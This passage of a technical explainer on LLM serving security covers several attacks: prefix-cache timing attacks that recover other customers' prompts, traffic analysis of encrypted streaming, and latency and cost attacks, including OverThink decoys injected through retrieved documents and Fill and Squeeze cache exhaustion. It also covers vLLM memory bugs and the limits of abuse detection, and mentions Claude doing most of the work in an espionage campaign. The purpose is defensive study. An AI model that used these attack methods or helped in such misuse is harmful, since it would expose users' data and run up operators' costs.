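PromptPeek, an attack published in 2025, showed that this works on shared caches in engines such as vLLM and SGLang. Zhou and colleagues explain that it exploits both the cache and the scheduling policies that accompany it. If an engine serves the request with the longest cached match first, the attacker can tell which guess was right from the order in which the responses come back. The PromptPeek researchers tested the attack on engines they ran themselves.

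Commercial services are harder to attack. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one extra cached token, and a single wrong guess ruins every guess after it. They also note that an earlier laboratory attack needed more than 200 measurements per token and had to clear the cache between measurements.

In a small test in 2026, Sun and colleagues recovered eight secret words through one production relay. A "victim" account that they controlled sent a known text followed by the secret words, each from a list of four. The attacking account tried each word on the list in turn and read the reported number of cached tokens. To cancel out the effect of its own guesses, it also sent matching requests with a different opening that the victim had never used, and subtracted those counts. At every position, the result for the correct word was exactly one token higher than for the other three. The experiment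 took 258 requests, half of which repeated the test without the victim to confirm that the signal disappeared.

The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the four candidates and used a relay that reported cached tokens one at a time. Some routes report them only in blocks of 128, which hides most single-token gains. With 2,048 candidates per position, Sun and colleagues estimate that recovering eight words would take 98,370 requests, and they found no production service where general extraction was reliable. Reading a stranger's email this way is therefore still unproven, but checking whether someone has sent a known document takes little effort on a relay that pools its customers.

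Customers may share a retrieval database as well as a cache. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes how a customer could craft a search whose numerical encoding lies close to that of another customer's data, so that the database returns a private document. It recommends that every request carry a token identifying the customer, and that the retriever, cache and model each check it before returning anything.

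### What encrypted messages reveal

Someone who watches the network doesn't need an account with the provider. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model generates it. Encryption hides the content of each message but hardly changes its length:

encrypted size = original size + a constant

Suppose that the constant part of each message is 100 bytes and an observer sees messages of 104, 107, 103 and 109 bytes. The tokens then have 4, 7, 3 and 9 characters, counting spaces. Many phrases fit these lengths, including "Your refund is approved", but a language model trained on such patterns can pick the most likely one. Zhou and colleagues report that Weiss and colleagues, in a 2024 study, reconstructed 29% of the answers in traffic from commercial assistants and inferred the topic of 55%. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length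 to each message.

A provider can also send several tokens at a time, which hides their individual lengths. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could still recognise the subject of a conversation. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, and more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They used the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages to train classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models on a measure that combines missed targets and false alarms, where 100% is perfect.

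McDonald and Bar Or project that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. This is the most alarming figure, but they advise reading it conservatively, and arithmetic supports them. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true rate could still be about 2.6 false alarms per 10,000. At that rate, if an observer caught 20% of the target conversations, only 7% of the conversations flagged would concern money laundering. Real traffic is also more varied than the test questions. However, an observer could do better by collecting more training data or watching the same person repeatedly.

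McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Classifier's score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of random length in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

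Grouping five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. The researchers also judge that random padding probably makes current attacks impractical, even though it changed the score only modestly. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. All the published scores predate these fixes.

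The support assistant sends complete replies by email, so it can avoid streaming. If the company asked the provider for each answer in one piece, an observer would see only its total length. That length can still reveal something about the content. McDonald and Bar Or cite research that inferred a translation's target language from the number of tokens in the output. Similarly, an observer could tell a three-paragraph refusal of a refund from a one-line approval.

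### What the defences cost and who can use them

Separate caches stop customers from testing for each other's prompts, but text that customers have in common must then be processed again for each of them. Researchers disagree about how much efficiency this loses. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small because different users seldom send prompts with long matching openings. *CachePrune* (2026) argues that separation removes most of the efficiency gained from caching.

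The penalty for separating users' caches depends on how much of their text overlaps. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that different users had 25% of cached text in common in one collection of conversations and 63% in a set of task prompts. Separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter model. Coding agents are an extreme case because thousands of customers send the same long instructions. For such prompts, Sun and colleagues calculate that complete separation would multiply the cost by 2.29 to 3.14.

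The same 2025 paper proposes SafeKV, which shares only text that a detector judges harmless. Zhou and colleagues report that SafeKV blocked more than 94% of timing attacks on average and removed up to 40.58% of the extra delay that full separation causes. But nobody has tested the detector against an attacker who knows how it works. A detector may also recognise a phone number but miss the name of a blender the company hasn't announced.

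A provider could instead delay replies that use the cache so that they take as long as replies that don't. It would still save computation, but customers would lose the faster replies. They might also have to give up their discount, since a bill that lists cached tokens reveals the same information as the response time.

Unlike these measures, confidential computing hides a prompt from the provider itself. It uses hardware that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the machine's administrators. In a process called attestation, the hardware also signs a record of the software it has loaded, which a customer can check before sending anything. Zhou and colleagues report that confidential computing slows most language-model queries on Nvidia's Hopper processors by less than 7%, and by almost nothing for larger models and longer texts.

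Researchers have published attacks on confidential hardware for years. Some use side channels, such as a program's pattern of memory use. Others exploit transient execution, in which a processor starts work it may not need and leaves traces after discarding the results. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) ranks physical access as the strongest of its four levels of attacker access, because it allows attacks such as copying the contents of memory or connecting to a chip's debugging port. Confidential hardware therefore offers good protection against a curious administrator but less against a skilled attacker who holds the machine. By itself, it also doesn't prevent leaks through a prefix cache shared inside the protected area, because another customer can time the replies from outside.

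With cryptographic inference, the customer doesn't have to trust the hardware. In secure multi-party computation, the customer splits every number into random-looking shares and sends them to different servers. For example, 7 could become 20 and −13. If a step of the model multiplies by 3, one server computes 60 and the other −39. The two results add up to 21, although neither server received the 7. Other steps, such as the softmax function, can't be computed on each share separately, so the servers exchange many messages to complete them.

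PUMA, an early system of this kind and the first evaluated on a 7-billion-parameter model, took about five minutes per token. A 100-token reply about the blender would have taken more than eight hours. Later protocols reduced the communication between servers, but in their 2026 survey Zhou and colleagues still described such systems as orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. Most of the systems they reviewed had run only much smaller models.

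| Defence | Whom it keeps out | Cost | Who can switch it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Other customers | 2.3% to 38.9% more delay in one study, or up to about three times the cost for long shared prompts | Whoever runs the engine; a relay's customer by using its own provider key |
| SafeKV | Other customers, if the detector is right | Part of the delay of separate caches | Whoever runs the engine |
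| Padding and grouping | Network observers, partly | Larger messages or less even streaming | Provider; the operator can also turn off streaming |
| Confidential hardware | The provider's administrators | Under 7% for most queries | Provider |
| Cryptographic inference | The provider | Orders of magnitude more delay | Provider, with matching software at the customer's end |

The appliance company can change little about how its provider runs the service unless the provider cooperates. But it can replace names and addresses with placeholders before sending an email to the model, then restore them in the reply. This hides the obvious identifiers from the provider and from anyone testing the cache, but it doesn't hide the complaint itself.

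### Choosing who shares a cache

The engineer who decides which customers share a cache is often trying to reduce a bill. *Governing the KV Cache* reports that vLLM has had a request field called cache_salt since version 0.9, which holds the secret value that keeps customers' cached text separate. If a company runs vLLM itself and leaves this field empty, its customers share a cache, even if nobody there thought of that as a security decision.

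The value has to come from the operator's own login records. If customers can choose it, an attacker can enter the victim's. Sun and colleagues recommend computing it with a keyed hash, a function that only the holder of a secret key K can evaluate:

separating value = hash(K, customer's identity, model, provider)

They tested this on one gateway with OpenAI as the provider. When two customers shared a value, one customer's text appeared in the other's cache in all three trials. With separate values this never happened, and each customer could still reuse their own text. However, the OpenAI field that carried the value is meant for routing requests to servers. Fahey warns that two customers could still be routed to the same server, so the field does not guarantee that their caches stay separate.

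An operator can let all customers share the public instructions and start separating them just before the private text, by adding the customer's value there. In a simulation with 5,713 requests, Sun and colleagues found that this raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5% and exposed no private text to other customers.

The appliance company could use the same arrangement to keep its own customers apart, since its provider treats all ten thousand as a single tenant. The danger is small while the assistant answers by email, because delivery delays hide a difference of a fraction of a second, but it would grow if the company added live chat. If the API has no field for the value, the company could put it in the prompt, between its instructions and the customer's message. This adds about 17 to 24 tokens and may make the model's answers less accurate. In one set of local tests, two versions of such a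 marker cut correct answers from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85, although a trial of 48 requests to a commercial model found no harm.

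## How can requests slow a service or inflate its costs?

Two emails of the same length can cost very different amounts to answer. When a model generates one token at a time, a 4,000-token answer takes roughly ten times as many runs as a 400-token answer. Anyone who can influence how much the model writes can affect how long it runs and what the operator pays.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that slow AI systems, from chatbots to self-driving cars. A classical denial-of-service attack floods a network with traffic, but a latency attack may need only one normal-looking request that makes the model do an unusual amount of work. It can therefore pass filters that count requests or measure their size. Most of the surveyed attacks increase the number of items that an internal stage must process, such as tokens, reasoning steps or candidate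 objects in a picture.

### Inputs that maximise computation

Suppose the appliance company ran a vision model that looks for cracks in customers' photographs. Many object detectors propose a large number of overlapping boxes, then compare them to discard duplicates. In the worst case, n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. An attacker can alter a picture so that the detector proposes thousands of false boxes. The detector may still find the crack, so a monitor that checks only accuracy would miss the attack.

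Other attacks undo computational savings built into a model. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, and a "sponge example" is an input that leaves few zeros to skip. Gu and colleagues note that software for ordinary graphics processors generally doesn't skip scattered zeros, so this attack matters mainly on specialised hardware. Some models also save work by stopping early on easy inputs or by running only some of their parts. An attacker can craft an input that prevents these savings, in some cases making the model do as much computation as one without the shortcut, or more.

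### Prompts that prolong the answer

A language model stops writing when it generates an end token or reaches a length limit. If the model had the same probability q of generating the end token at every step, its average answer would be 1/q tokens long. Lowering q from 1/400 to 1/20,000 would lengthen the average answer from 400 tokens to 20,000. In a real model the probability changes from step to step, but lowering it still tends to lengthen the answer. One attack method, Engorgio, uses prompts that suppress the end token until the model reaches its limit. Other attackers request tasks that call for very long answers.

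### Documents that provoke needless reasoning

Reasoning models generate tokens to work through a problem before they answer, and providers bill for those tokens even when the customer never sees them. According to Zhou and colleagues, hidden reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one.

In an attack called OverThink, the attacker hides decoy problems in a document that the application will retrieve. The model works through them before answering the real question as usual. Zhou and colleagues report slowdowns of up to 18 times on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, and up to 46 times on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. A typical document might cause a much smaller slowdown.

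The decoys enter the context the same way as an indirect prompt injection, but the attacker doesn't need the model to disobey anyone. The assistant would send the customer a correct reply and refund the right amount to the right card, so the company's payment rules would have nothing to block.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

Suppose the appliance company receives 1,000 emails a day, the model generates 400 tokens for each, and the provider charges $15 per million output tokens. All the figures in this example are invented. The output then costs

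requests × output tokens per request × price per token = 1,000 × 400 × $0.000015 = $6 a day

In one attack, somebody sends 200 extra emails a day, each of which makes the assistant generate 20,000 tokens. In another, the attacker plants decoy problems on a supplier's web page and sends no emails. The assistant retrieves that page for 300 of the usual 1,000 emails and generates 18 times as many tokens for each.

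| Day | Output tokens | Cost without a cap | Cost with a cap of 1,000 tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 × 400 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Hostile emails | 1,000 × 400 + 200 × 20,000 | $66.00 | $9.00 |
| Doctored web page | 700 × 400 + 300 × 7,200 | $36.60 | $8.70 |

Zhou and colleagues point out that when a service bills by output token, whoever pays for the request bears the cost of these attacks. An attacker who calls the API directly pays for the tokens, unless the key is stolen. The sender of the hostile emails pays almost nothing, while the company's bill rises elevenfold. Whoever wrote the web page never contacts the service. The 300 customers whose emails trigger the extra reasoning have done nothing wrong, so blocking them would make things worse.

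The cap removes most of the extra cost in both attacks, but it can also stop the assistant from working. If hidden reasoning counts towards the 1,000 tokens, the model may use them all on the decoys and never reach the reply. The company would then save about $28, but up to 300 customers would get no answer.

An output cap also does not limit input. If every email arrives with a 5,000-token prompt and input costs $3 per million tokens, the 200 hostile emails add another $3 a day.

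### Request patterns that exploit the scheduler

A long answer is expensive for whoever pays for it, but it may barely affect other users. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* by running an 8-billion-parameter model in vLLM on a single Nvidia L40S processor, with up to 16 requests in a batch. Even when 50% to 75% of the requests came from a strong attack that prolongs outputs, other users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token and about 7% longer for each later token.

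Because the scheduler picks a new batch at every step, a practice called continuous batching, a short request can enter, finish and leave while a long one is still running. Wang and colleagues show that if the server has spare capacity and free memory,

average extra wait for the first token ≤ time to process the hostile prompt ÷ batch size

For example, if the hostile prompt takes 400 milliseconds to process and the batch holds 16 requests, the average extra wait is at most 25 milliseconds. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the hostile answer.

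The result no longer holds when memory runs out. Every token in progress needs space in the KV cache:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For each token, every layer of the model caches keys and values in parallel sets called heads. A model with 36 layers, 8 heads per layer, 128 numbers per head for each key or value, and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token, where the first 2 counts keys and values. If 25 gigabytes of memory are free, the cache can hold about 170,000 tokens, so 17 requests of 10,000 tokens each would fill it.

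In Wang and colleagues' Fill and Squeeze attack, long answers first fill the cache until the scheduler has no room for the next request in the queue. If the scheduler admits requests strictly in order, later requests also have to wait, even if they are small enough to fit. The attacker then adds just enough load to keep the server at its limit, so the scheduler repeatedly pauses running requests to free memory and has to restore their cached data by copying it back or recomputing it. A few extra tokens from the attacker can make the server redo thousands of tokens of other users' work.

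The attacker in this study is an ordinary customer who cannot see how full the cache is. But generating a token takes longer when the cache holds more data, so the attacker can estimate this by timing the tokens in the answers they receive. The attacker can then send expensive requests only when they are needed.

In the tests on vLLM, users waited 75 to 742 times as long for a first token as under normal traffic. Compared with earlier latency attacks, the attack made the first token take 20 to 280 times as long and each later token 1.5 to 4 times as long, and it cost the attacker 30% to 40% less.

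These figures apply to customers who share an engine with the attacker. If a large provider spreads its traffic over many engines, the attacker would have to fill each one or find a way to reach a particular victim's engine. The method also depends on seeing when individual tokens arrive, so sending tokens in groups would probably make the cache harder to read.

### When a slowdown becomes an outage

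Gu and colleagues argue that the size of a slowdown is by itself a poor measure of the harm to a service. Much depends on the service's spare capacity and whether delayed work piles up. For example, if a server can answer 100 requests a minute and receives 60, an attack that adds 30% to the work per request lowers its capacity to about 77 a minute, and the server still keeps up. An attack that doubles the work lowers its capacity to 50, so the queue grows by ten requests a minute and reaches 600 after an hour.

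The consequences of a delay also depend on what the service is for. A customer who emails about a blender won't notice if the reply takes another minute, but the same delay would make a live chat unusable. In a self-driving car, detecting a pedestrian one second late can be as bad as not detecting them at all.

### Memory bugs that an update removes

A server can also run out of memory because of a programming error. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, describes such a flaw, CVE-2026-116177, in the code that prepares images for Nvidia's Nemotron-VL models. That code changed an image-size setting for the whole program, and an attacker could then use up the server's memory with a specially made image, without logging in. Ferris, who links to vLLM's advisory, rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and reports that it affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x and is fixed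 in 0.25.0.

vLLM released the fixed version earlier than Ferris reported. Ferris wrote on 26 October 2026 that vLLM had patched the flaw that week, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026), published on 17 August, already listed version 0.26.0 as the fix for a different bug, and vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* was online by the end of August. An operator who kept vLLM up to date over the summer was probably safe before the flaw became widely known.

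A limit protects a server only if the software applies it early enough, as two related vLLM bugs show. vLLM limits audio files to 25 megabytes by default, but according to Debian's *CVE-2026-55646*, versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 loaded the whole file into memory before checking its size, so a very large upload could crash the server. NVD's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) classifies this as uncontrolled resource consumption. Lutra Security records a similar bug, in which two of vLLM's functions for turning tokens back into text processed data supplied by the caller before enforcing the limits on length and response size.

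Version 0.24.0 fixed the audio bug, 0.25.0 the image bug and 0.26.0 the text bug, so an operator needs 0.26.0 or later to fix all three. If updating has to wait, Ferris recommends requiring a login and restricting who can send images. These updates don't make a 20,000-token answer any cheaper, because the model's developers intended it to be able to write long answers.

### What quotas, caps and scaling can do

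A quota on requests is a weak defence against an attack that needs few requests. In the example bill, the hostile emails are a sixth of the day's traffic but produce about 91% of the output tokens. A quota on tokens would track cost more closely. The appliance company would have to apply it to each sender, because the provider sees only one account, and a quota on that account would cut off every customer at once. Even a limit per sender wouldn't stop the doctored web page, because its extra tokens are spread over 300 innocent people.

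Gu and colleagues distinguish between limits on the work that enters an expensive stage and limits on the results that leave it. Trimming every reply to 200 words after the model has finished saves nothing, because the company has already paid for the full reply. A limit that stops generation, including hidden reasoning, saves money. For the support assistant, keeping the retrieved text short would also help, as would turning off extended reasoning for routine emails, if the provider allows it. Difficult complaints might then get worse answers.

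A spending cap limits the financial loss but lets the attacker cause an outage. If the company set a hard limit of $20 a day and the hostile emails arrived at a steady rate, the assistant would reach the limit after about seven hours and answer nobody for the rest of the day. A lower limit that sends an alert or moves emails to human staff would give the company time to react before the assistant stops answering.

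Automatic scaling has the opposite effect because it adds servers when demand rises, so customers keep getting answers and the company pays for the attack. If the company ran its own model on one rented server at $4 an hour, an attack that made the system start nine more would cost an extra $864 a day. The company can limit the number of servers, but customers will have to wait once the system reaches that limit. The company therefore has to decide in advance how much it will pay to stay online during an attack.

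Whoever runs the engine decides how it schedules requests. A scheduler could let small requests overtake a large one that doesn't fit in memory, although the large request might then wait indefinitely. It could also reserve part of the cache for each customer, but this would leave memory idle whenever a customer sent few requests. Wang and colleagues mention an existing scheduler, VTC, that tries to give customers equal shares of the server. They argue that current designs cope with occasional bursts of long requests but struggle with someone who deliberately keeps the memory full.

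### How much research covers these attacks

Researchers have paid much less attention to availability and cost than to jailbreaks and prompt injection. Zhou and colleagues sorted their 120 studies by security goal. A study could count towards several goals, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Security goal | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural integrity (the model follows its rules) | 53 | 44.2% |
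| Confidentiality of users and data | 46 | 38.3% |
| Confidentiality of the model and application | 25 | 20.8% |
| Service integrity | 7 | 5.8% |
| Availability and cost | 5 | 4.2% |
| Accountability (tracing outputs and auditing behaviour) | 5 | 4.2% |

The last three goals together account for 16 studies, or 13.3%, counting once the study that covers two of them. The true imbalance may be larger, because Zhou and colleagues included only a representative sample of the large literature on behavioural integrity, which understates its share. But it may be smaller because, they warn, their counts for less-studied subjects are lower bounds.

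None of the 50 defences they coded is aimed at availability and cost. Such defences do exist, though. Gu and colleagues devote a section of their survey to them, and VTC's fair sharing addresses part of the problem. Operators also rely on ordinary engineering measures such as quotas and timeouts, which research papers seldom present as new defences.

Three industry lists of AI security threats include resource abuse. One of them, the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications, calls it "unbounded consumption" and includes "denial of wallet", an attack meant to run up the victim's bill. The generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards institute, doesn't list resource abuse as a risk. Zhou and colleagues found no public benchmark for cost attacks, so operators who want to compare defences have to build their own tests.

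## What should operators monitor, and how well does detection work?

A single request reveals little about its sender's intent, so detection depends on how much traffic an observer can compare. An observer can look beyond a single session to an account's history over weeks, or to what a group of accounts has in common.

| Level | What an observer can compare | Attack that may first show here |
|---|---|---|
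| Request | Text, attachments, tool call, number of tokens | A refund to an unfamiliar card |
| Session | Order and spacing of requests, refusals so far | Repeated attempts to extract the system prompt |
| Account | Volume, topics, spending and locations over weeks | Use of a stolen key |
| Group of accounts | Shared payment methods, network addresses, wording and timing | Distillation spread over many accounts |

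Anthropic's February report on distillation contains an example from the last row, a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many honest analysts might write the same prompt, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. The accounts Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used several types of account.

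Comparing more traffic does not always help because, as Lee notes, a total over an account's whole life makes the start of an attack hard to see. If a thief used the appliance company's key to double its traffic for two days, the annual total would rise by only about half a percent. Lee's compromise is to judge each session alongside the account's previous seven days.

The provider and the operator also see different groups. The provider can compare thousands of accounts but cannot tell the appliance company's customers apart. The company can, so it could notice one sender trying twenty wordings of a false refund procedure. It could never notice a distillation campaign, because it knows nothing about the provider's other tenants.

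### Six kinds of record

ETSI's standard requires operators to log system and user actions. It only recommends that they analyse the logs for breaches and unexpected behaviour, and that they monitor a model's internal states where that would help. If the model is rented, only the provider can monitor its internal states.

For the support assistant, the useful records fall into six kinds, and each has a blind spot.

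| Record | Warning sign | Attack that may leave this record looking normal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including retrieved documents | Text that gives the assistant orders | Distillation through ordinary questions |
| Outputs | Replies that quote the system prompt | A false refund with a polite, accurate-looking reply |
| Tool calls | Refunds to new cards, or an unusual number of them | A false warranty term |
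| Latency | Longer waits without more requests | Most jailbreaks |
| Spending | More tokens per email | An injected refund, which needs few extra tokens |
| Server events | Crashes, restarts, a full cache | The cache bug that changed an answer without an error |

Companies tend to give these records to different teams. In the case of the doctored web page that set off needless reasoning, the finance team would see a larger bill and might blame a busy week. Engineers would see slow responses, and the support team would see correct replies. Someone who compared the three records could find that every expensive request had retrieved the same page.

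To make that comparison possible, the company's application can give each email an identifier and attach it to every retrieval, model call and refund that follows. This gets harder as more systems are involved. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as the main barrier to monitoring a system's operation. The report, written for NIST, draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

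Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operation, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The papers they reviewed discussed security more than the workshop participants did, and both sources discussed operation comparatively little. Participants complained that they often didn't know what to measure, or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. The report catalogues such problems but does not test any monitoring method, so it gives operators no detection rates to plan with.

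### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives a million requests, and one in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then catches 99 of the 100 malicious requests but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Staff receive 10,098 alarms, of which about one in a hundred is real.

In general, if a share p of requests is malicious, and the detector catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest,

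share of alarms that are real = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p:

| Share of requests that are malicious | Real alarms per million requests | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 5% | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |

Nobody outside the providers knows the true share. Lee assumes it is between 0.01% and 5% of requests on a service that checks its customers' identities, and calls the lower figure deliberately conservative.

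When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few attacks. In the example, catching all 100 malicious requests would add one real alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alarms and make half of the remaining alarms real. Some classifiers come fairly close to that rate. Cunningham and colleagues reported that the version of Anthropic's weapons classifier that used the least compute refused 0.05% of real traffic. But if only one request in 10,000 were malicious, at most a fifth of those refusals could be correct.

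It also helps to look at all of an account's requests together. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests at random, about one in 7,000 honest users who each sent 50 requests would collect five or more flags. But real mistakes are not random, so a pest-control firm that asks about poisons every day could trip the same filter every day.

A small operator can tolerate many false alarms for each real attack. At these rates, the appliance company's 1,000 daily emails would trigger ten false alarms a day and include one real attack every ten days. An employee could review ten emails in half an hour, but after a hundred false alarms, the employee might read the next alert less carefully. A provider that handled 100 million requests a day would get a million false alarms daily, which no team of reviewers could read.

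### Lee's simulated service

Lee tested a detector that judges sessions. Lee knows of no public collection of labelled attacks on language models, and providers have reasons not to release one, since it would reveal how many attacks got through and attackers could use it to learn what detectors check for. Lee therefore built a simulated provider and published the resulting data.

The simulator first draws a type of attack, a type of attacker and a level of skill. These determine how many accounts a campaign has, how much equipment the accounts share and how each one behaves from day to day. A distillation campaign has about 12 accounts on average, which imitate casual users at first and then harvest answers for a median of about 33 days. The campaign ends when it has covered 80% of its subject or lost 70% of its accounts. If the provider suspends some accounts, skilled attackers shift the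 work to the others.

In the simulation, a distillation account in full operation looks much like a heavy legitimate user. It runs about four sessions a day, compared with five for the legitimate user, and its prompts look just as safe. The clearest difference is that the gaps between its requests vary by only about 8 seconds, compared with about 45 seconds for a person.

The detector is a gradient-boosted classifier, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs include the number of requests, their timing, the refusals so far and the number of accounts that share a device. Lee added noise to inputs that a real provider could only estimate. No account appeared in both the training and the test data, and the test data came from a later period.

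Lee then graded the same detector against three sets of labels. The true labels exist only because the simulator created the attacks. Investigators' labels are trustworthy but arrive weeks late and cover only some attackers. Operational labels come from the provider's suspensions, so they include some innocent accounts and miss or misname many attacks. Lee trained the detector on operational labels, which are mostly what a real security team has.

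Precision is the share of alarms caused by real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of sessions that are malicious.

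| Labels used for grading | Sessions labelled malicious | AUPRC | Precision at 1% false alarms | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.22% | 0.993 | 76.7% | 99.3% |
| Investigators' | 0.70% | 0.609 | 36.0% | 80.1% |
| Operational | 1.47% | 0.313 | 36.0% | 37.9% |

Lee concludes that the detector is more accurate than the operational labels. When it flags an attacker whom the provider never suspended, the correct alarm counts as a mistake in the operational score. The true labels confirm this explanation in the simulation. A real team that measured an operational score of 0.313 would have no true labels, so it could not tell whether bad labels or a bad detector produced that score. To find out, it would have to pay investigators to examine a sample of sessions, including many that raised no alarm.

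The 76.7% precision also depends on how common attacks are in the simulation. If only one session in 10,000 were malicious, precision would fall to about 1% at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

Lee's detector also tries to name the type of attack, which decides which team should respond. It gives each session a probability for "harmless" and for each of eight attack types. The obvious rule is to choose the most probable one. That rule was right for 98.3% of sessions, which means very little when about 97% are harmless. A better measure is F1, which combines precision and recall for one class:

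F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all nine classes, so a rare attack counts as much as harmless traffic. Labeling each session with its most probable class scored only 0.295. The detector often gave a distillation session a much higher probability of distillation than it gave other sessions, but "harmless" was still more probable, so the session was labeled harmless.

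Lee's best alternative labels a session harmless if the probability that it is harmless is at least 95%. Otherwise, it divides each attack's probability by that attack's threshold and picks the attack with the largest ratio. If no attack reaches its threshold, it labels the session harmless. Suppose a session has a 90% probability of being harmless, 6% of being distillation and 4% of being a jailbreak, and the thresholds, invented for this example, are 2% for distillation and 4% for jailbreaks. The ratios are 3 and 1, so the rule picks distillation.

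| Class | AUPRC | F1, most probable class | F1, thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.883 | 0.006 | 0.830 |
| Distillation | 0.794 | 0.000 | 0.653 |
| Harmful use, such as extortion or malware | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.466 |
| Denial of service | 0.661 | 0.616 | 0.513 |
| Networks of fake accounts | 0.801 | 0.475 | 0.379 |
| Stolen credentials | 0.615 | 0.451 | 0.337 |
| Data extraction | 0.135 | 0.073 | 0.184 |
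| Misuse of agents | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.042 |
| Harmless | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |

Macro-F1 rose to 0.489 and accuracy to 99.2%. Three attack types became harder to identify, so a provider worried mostly about stolen keys might prefer a different rule. Lee compared six alternatives on the test data and picked the best after seeing the scores, so the chosen rule's scores are probably slightly too high.

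These figures come from a single-author preprint and one synthetic dataset. The detector's most important signals included request volume, coverage of a subject and shared equipment, which the simulator also uses to make attackers differ from ordinary users. Lee leaves open how far the result is circular and expects detection to be harder on real traffic. The simulated attackers react to suspensions but do not study the detector and adapt to fool it. Published defences against prompt injection did far worse once attackers adapted in this way. The finding about labels should carry over to real services better than the score of 0.993, because any team that learns about attacks late and incompletely will misjudge its detector.

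The eight attack types also omit indirect prompt injection, which matters for the support assistant. The provider would receive the false refund procedure through the appliance company's own legitimate account, so a detector that looks for malicious accounts would find none to flag.

### What real services report

AI companies' reports on attacks they have caught show that detection can work, but not how often it does. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Lee cites another Anthropic report, on a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a human operator could type. Campaigns that ran more slowly and didn't share payment methods may have gone undetected, and those would be missing from the reports.

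Ban figures only partly show how often accounts are banned by mistake. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July, reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of the year. Users appealed 398,000 times, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The true error rate is probably above 0.4%, because some innocent users never appeal, and below 10.6%, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

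Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and received 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 (4.2%) succeeded. Bans reached 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, according to the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting*, and then rose almost eightfold. More abuse, more users and stricter detection could each explain the jump. Many of the bans may be unrelated to attacks, since Anthropic also bans people for breaching its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country. The figures don't include attackers whom Anthropic never banned, so they can't be used to calculate recall.

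### Telling drift from attack

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour, with or without an attacker. NCSC and CISA advise operators to watch for sudden and gradual changes that affect security, and to be able to identify both intrusions and natural drift. Telling the two apart is difficult because they can produce the same measurements.

Suppose the support assistant normally grants refunds for 5% of its 1,000 daily emails, or about 50 a day. If refunds are independent of one another, chance alone gives a standard deviation of

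√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9

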